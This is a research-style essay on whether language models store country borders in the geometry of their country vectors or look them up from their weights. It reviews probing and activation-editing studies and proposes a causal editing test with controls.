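Averaging s(A, B) and s(B, A) removes the effect of order, and the difference between them measures it. Researchers can rank all 11,781 pairs drawn from the UN members that have land borders by this average, then compare the resulting average precision with the probe's. A general bias toward "no" doesn't affect the ranking, because it lowers every score by a similar amount. If the questions rank the pairs much better than the probe does, the model is using information that the probe can't read from the two separate vectors.

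## Where the model holds the relation and whether it uses it

A model could answer "Does Latvia border Lithuania?" correctly in two ways. On the geometry hypothesis, the vectors for the two countries already indicate that the countries share a border, even if the model computed each vector from a separate sentence. On the retrieval hypothesis, the vectors mostly identify the countries, and the model stores the border as a fact in its weights and looks it up only when the context requires it.

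### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | Geometry | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair probe on isolated names, with new countries in the test set | Beats region, distance and the other baselines | Does no better than the baselines |
| Probe on a sentence naming both countries | Works whatever the sentence is about | Works mainly when the sentence raises the question of a border |
| Direct questions | Mostly right, with errors on close pairs that don't touch | Mostly right, with errors on borders that texts seldom state |

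Accuracy on direct questions can't distinguish between the hypotheses, although the pattern of errors might. Probing the model on a sentence that names both countries is more useful. By the end of "Does Latvia border Lithuania?", attention has combined information from the two names, so a linear probe on the last token's vector could detect the border without a separate rule for combining the two countries' vectors. If the probe works equally well after "She has visited Latvia and Lithuania", which doesn't require the model to look up a border, that favours the geometry hypothesis.

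Isolated names give the clearest test, but the model might add a list of neighbours to Latvia's vector as soon as it processes the name. A pair probe could then succeed even though the list came from the weights. The test therefore shows when information about the border becomes available, but not where the model stores it permanently.

### What a network learns from a list of edges

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe two ways to memorise which nodes of a network touch. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the score for a link is

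associative memory: Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all linked pairs

geometric memory: Φ(u)·Φ(v)

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W is a lookup table. W has the same form as the matrix that lets a bilinear probe fit any border map, real or invented. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the network's structure, including how many steps apart two nodes are when they aren't directly linked.

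To see which kind of memory develops, the researchers trained language-model architectures from scratch on a network of separate chains that meet at a hub. Most training examples were a node followed by an adjacent node. The models also practised finding the route from the hub to the end of some chains. They then had to name the first step towards the end of a chain they hadn't practised. With associative memory, this would take up to ten lookups in a row. On networks of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy reached 100% in some settings. Even models trained only on adjacent pairs gave the two ends of a chain similar vectors.

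Geometric memory therefore developed without any training on distant pairs. This was surprising because a lookup table is easier to learn. On small networks, the lookup table formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The table also takes up about as little space as the geometry when links are sparse. Links are sparse on the border map, which has about two borders for every country with a land border.

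The chain of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania shows what such a geometry would mean for borders, ignoring the countries' other neighbours. A table of their borders has 1 for each pair that shares a border and 0 elsewhere. It can be built from two patterns, each of which gives every country one number. The broad pattern gives Estonia 0.5, Latvia 0.71 and Lithuania 0.5, and the zigzag pattern gives them 0.5, −0.71 and 0.5. A pair's score under each pattern is the product of its two numbers, multiplied by √2 for the broad pattern or −√2 for the zigzag one. The two scores add up to the pair's entry in the table.

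| Pair | Broad pattern alone | Both patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Latvia | 0.50 | 1 |
| Latvia–Lithuania | 0.50 | 1 |
| Estonia–Lithuania | 0.35 | 0 |

The broad pattern makes the vectors look like a map, but it gives Estonia and Lithuania nearly as high a score as pairs that share a border. The zigzag pattern corrects this by giving neighbours opposite signs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found zigzag patterns in several of their models, with adjacent nodes far apart along some directions and nodes two steps apart close together. A learned-distance probe can't use a zigzag direction, because its score can only rise as places get closer. A symmetric bilinear probe can give the direction a negative weight, which is a reason to prefer it for borders.

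These networks learned only links between meaningless symbols. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that Transformers mix the two kinds of memory. Their results make it plausible that a language model could turn stated borders into geometry, but they don't show that any has.

### Associations between real countries

In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) studied real countries in GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM. For each country, they collected 100 news sentences that mentioned it and 300 that didn't, then found the units in each layer that best separated the two sets. They counted countries as similar if their lists of units overlapped, and used these overlaps to build a tree connecting each country to those most like it.

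With English news from American sources, about half of the countries were within two steps of real neighbours, counting both land and sea borders. Some of these matches would be expected by chance. In a random tree of 67 countries, the number used for generating text, each country has about five others within two steps. If four of the 66 other countries are real neighbours, five countries picked at random would include at least one of them about 28% of the time.

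The overlap may also reflect shared news topics, since the units came from whole sentences rather than isolated names. When the researchers translated the same sentences into Russian, Greek or Korean, the multilingual models' scores fell by more than half. The study therefore shows some association between nearby countries, but it can't show whether that association comes from geometry or retrieval.

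It also found a gap between what the units contain and what the models write. When the researchers switched on one country's units and asked for text about another, the output favoured powerful countries over nearby ones. The United States alone accounted for about 11.5% of all the people, places and other entities mentioned.

### How to test whether a model uses a direction

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that matches between a model's internal states and the world are easy to find, and count as representation only if the model exploits them in a way that explains its success at a task. A causal test checks for this by changing the vectors:

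1. Train a probe on the vectors at one layer, and scale its weights to length 1 to get a direction d.
2. Give the model a question and pause the computation at that layer.
3. Change the vector h for the relevant name along d.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the probability of each answer.
5. Repeat with a change of the same size in a random direction.

There are three common ways to make the change in step 3:

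add: h′ = h + αd

remove: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

swap: h′ = h + ((h₂ − h)·d)d

Here α sets the size of the change, μ is the average vector, and h₂ is the vector from a second input. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses addition, removal and random changes of the same size to study a direction that separates languages.

Swapping has the advantage of using a value the model actually produces for some input. In an arithmetic example from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, the model has to carry a one in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. Replacing the "carry" feature in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method produced the predicted answers 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2, so even a simple variable can be hard to isolate.

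### Relations that the prompt supplies

Several recent studies run causal tests on relations between items, but the models get those relations from the prompt rather than from training.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave models passages saying, for example, that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The vector for "Berlin" encoded that it belonged to the second person and the second relation. Moving vectors along the directions that encode these positions changed the models' answers in the predicted way, while random changes had little effect. These directions track order of mention, so they don't depend on facts about the real Berlin.

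Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They added a direction for "above" or "left" to a small Llama model's activations just before it answered where an object was. The model gave the matching answer in 74.3% of cases overall, with 100% for "above" and 5% for "behind". Since the answer is the relation word itself, the change may only have made that word more likely, without changing the object's position in any internal space.

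*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) uses the nearest equivalent to a table of borders. Each prompt contains an eight-by-eight grid, with YES or NO marking whether a row and a column are linked. Kobrosly altered the links, then replaced the vectors of the altered markers with those from the original prompt. This restored the original answer almost completely in Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Shifting all the markers' vectors by their average difference restored almost nothing. However, Kobrosly replaced the vectors at layer 5, where this may amount to little more than rewriting the YES and NO entries in the prompt.

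These studies show that models can use relations held in their vectors once a prompt has supplied them.

### Moving cities inside a model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether models use the locations that probes read from city vectors. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with under 2 billion parameters. Then they changed the vectors step by step to reduce the probe's error L:

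h ← h − ∂L/∂h

Reversing the sign moves the encoded location away from the true one. In the main test, GPT-Neo completed sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of", with the city's vector changed at layer 12.

Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true location, but fell to nearly zero after 80 steps away from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to its best, so more accurate locations couldn't help much. They take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the model uses location.

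The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Pushing a vector away from the truth has no natural stopping point, so 80 steps may produce a vector unlike any the model normally handles. The model could then fail at almost any question about the city. A comparison with random noise would help, but Chen and colleagues report one only for a different test, where the noise made no difference when a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's final vectors.

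In that classifier test, a targeted edit also moved Tokyo's encoded location to Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as expected if location matters, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer. A coordinate probe may also rely partly on which country a city belongs to, so the edit could have changed the country information directly. The study gives some evidence that location affects a model's answers about a city's country, but it doesn't test borders.

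### A network that learned Manhattan's streets

The closest precedent for a causal test of borders uses a real map but no language. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a move such as "north", and checked which intersections' directions grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

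They also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then reached the destination in at least one ride. The network therefore uses its encoded position to choose moves.

The results fit neither hypothesis neatly. Intersections had similar vectors mainly when they allowed the same moves, and closeness on the map mattered less. A probe based only on vector similarity would therefore miss many streets. But linear probes, one for each kind of move, identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases when starting from intersections not used in their training, so the network's states contained the connections in a general form.

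Earlier researchers concluded from the network's illegal moves that it was very far from having the right map. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of those moves to interference between the signals for different intersections, which made the network lose track of its position. A wrong answer about Latvia's borders could likewise come from confusing Latvia with another country.

| Study | Relation | Real geography? | Learned from |
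|---|---|---|---|
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Links in a network | No | Training |
| Faisal and Anastasopoulos | Associations between countries | Yes | Training |
| Dai and colleagues | Links between people and places | Real names, invented facts | Prompt |
| Tehenan and colleagues | Above, left, behind and so on | No | Prompt |
| Kobrosly | Links between rows and columns | No | Prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | A city's location and country | Yes | Training |
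| Beckmann and colleagues | Streets between intersections | Yes, without text | Training |

### Why removing a direction can mislead

A bilinear pair probe has no single border direction. This complicates the most obvious causal test, which is to remove the border information from Latvia's vector and see whether the model's answers get worse. The probe's score is uᵀMv + c, where u is Latvia's vector and v is the other country's. If M is symmetric, the direction that matters in u is Mv, which depends on the other country. Removing the direction for every possible partner could erase all 20 numbers of a compressed vector, including the information about the country's location and identity.

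Removal can also miss copies of the information that the model holds in other directions or at other tokens, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Borders also correlate with location, so removing a border direction may reduce accuracy only because it damages information about location.

Side effects are common even with carefully chosen directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports an edit on Llama 3.1 8B that had a success score of 0.56 but made 21% of previously correct answers about other concepts wrong. Geometric memory could make side effects worse for borders, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that facts stored in one shared arrangement are harder to edit separately.

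The effect of an edit can also depend on the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an edit that pushed a model towards "yes" in an empty prompt had the opposite effect after a long conversation about chakras. An edit to a border relation therefore needs testing with several prompts.

Random changes are a weak control for these tests. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so a random change may barely affect anything the model uses. A change of the same size to the model's representation of a different border is a stricter control.

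### The matching test for borders

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for directly measuring the side effects of changing one attribute of a city. Replacing the continent feature of Paris with that of Tokyo should change the model's answer for Paris's continent to Asia, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The Cause score is the share of target answers that change as intended, and the Iso score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The data cover 3,552 cities and attributes such as country, language and latitude, but no relations between cities.

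A border version would edit one country's vector so that the probe's verdict on one pair flips. If s is the current score for Latvia and Lithuania and t is the target score, the smallest edit to Latvia's vector is

u′ = u + (t − s)Mv / ‖Mv‖²

Interventions that aim for a chosen value have worked for other graded properties. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) used them to change how strongly a model favoured certain sentence structures after a verb.

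The edit would also change Latvia's scores with other countries. If w is Estonia's vector, the score for Latvia and Estonia changes by

(t − s)(Mv·Mw) / ‖Mv‖²

This could be large, because Estonia and Lithuania probably have similar vectors. The researcher can instead look for the smallest edit that leaves chosen scores unchanged. With 20 numbers per country, an edit can hold up to 19 scores fixed, provided that Mv isn't a weighted sum of their directions. Latitude, longitude, island status and Latvia's other three borders account for six of those scores.

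The next step is to ask the model questions it answered correctly before the edit. If the model uses the direction the probe found, its answers should be as follows.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does Latvia border Lithuania? | Yes | No |
| Can a train go from Latvia to Lithuania without crossing a third country? | Yes | No |
| Does Latvia border Estonia? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Latvia north of Lithuania? | Yes | Yes |
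| Is Latvia an island? | No | No |

The train question tests whether the model uses the border for something other than stating it. Putting Latvia first also helps, because in a model that reads from left to right, Latvia's vector can't reflect the later name "Lithuania". The probe should be trained on vectors from the same position and layer, and on pairs that include neither country.

The reverse edit replaces Estonia's value along Mv with Latvia's, which gives Estonia and Lithuania the same probe score as Latvia and Lithuania. If the model uses that direction, it should then wrongly answer that Estonia borders Lithuania.

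As a control, the researcher can repeat the edits with a probe trained on a map whose country names have been reassigned within regions. If those edits change the answers just as often, the original edits probably work by damaging the vectors. If only the original edits change the border answer, and answers to other questions stay the same, the model uses border information in the country's vector. If the original edits don't change the border answer, the model may be looking the border up from the country's identity, which the edit left intact, or using a copy of the border information elsewhere. Editing the vector at the question's final token, after any lookup, could help separate these explanations.

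No published study appears to have run this test on national borders, although a paper on another subject may include a small version of it.
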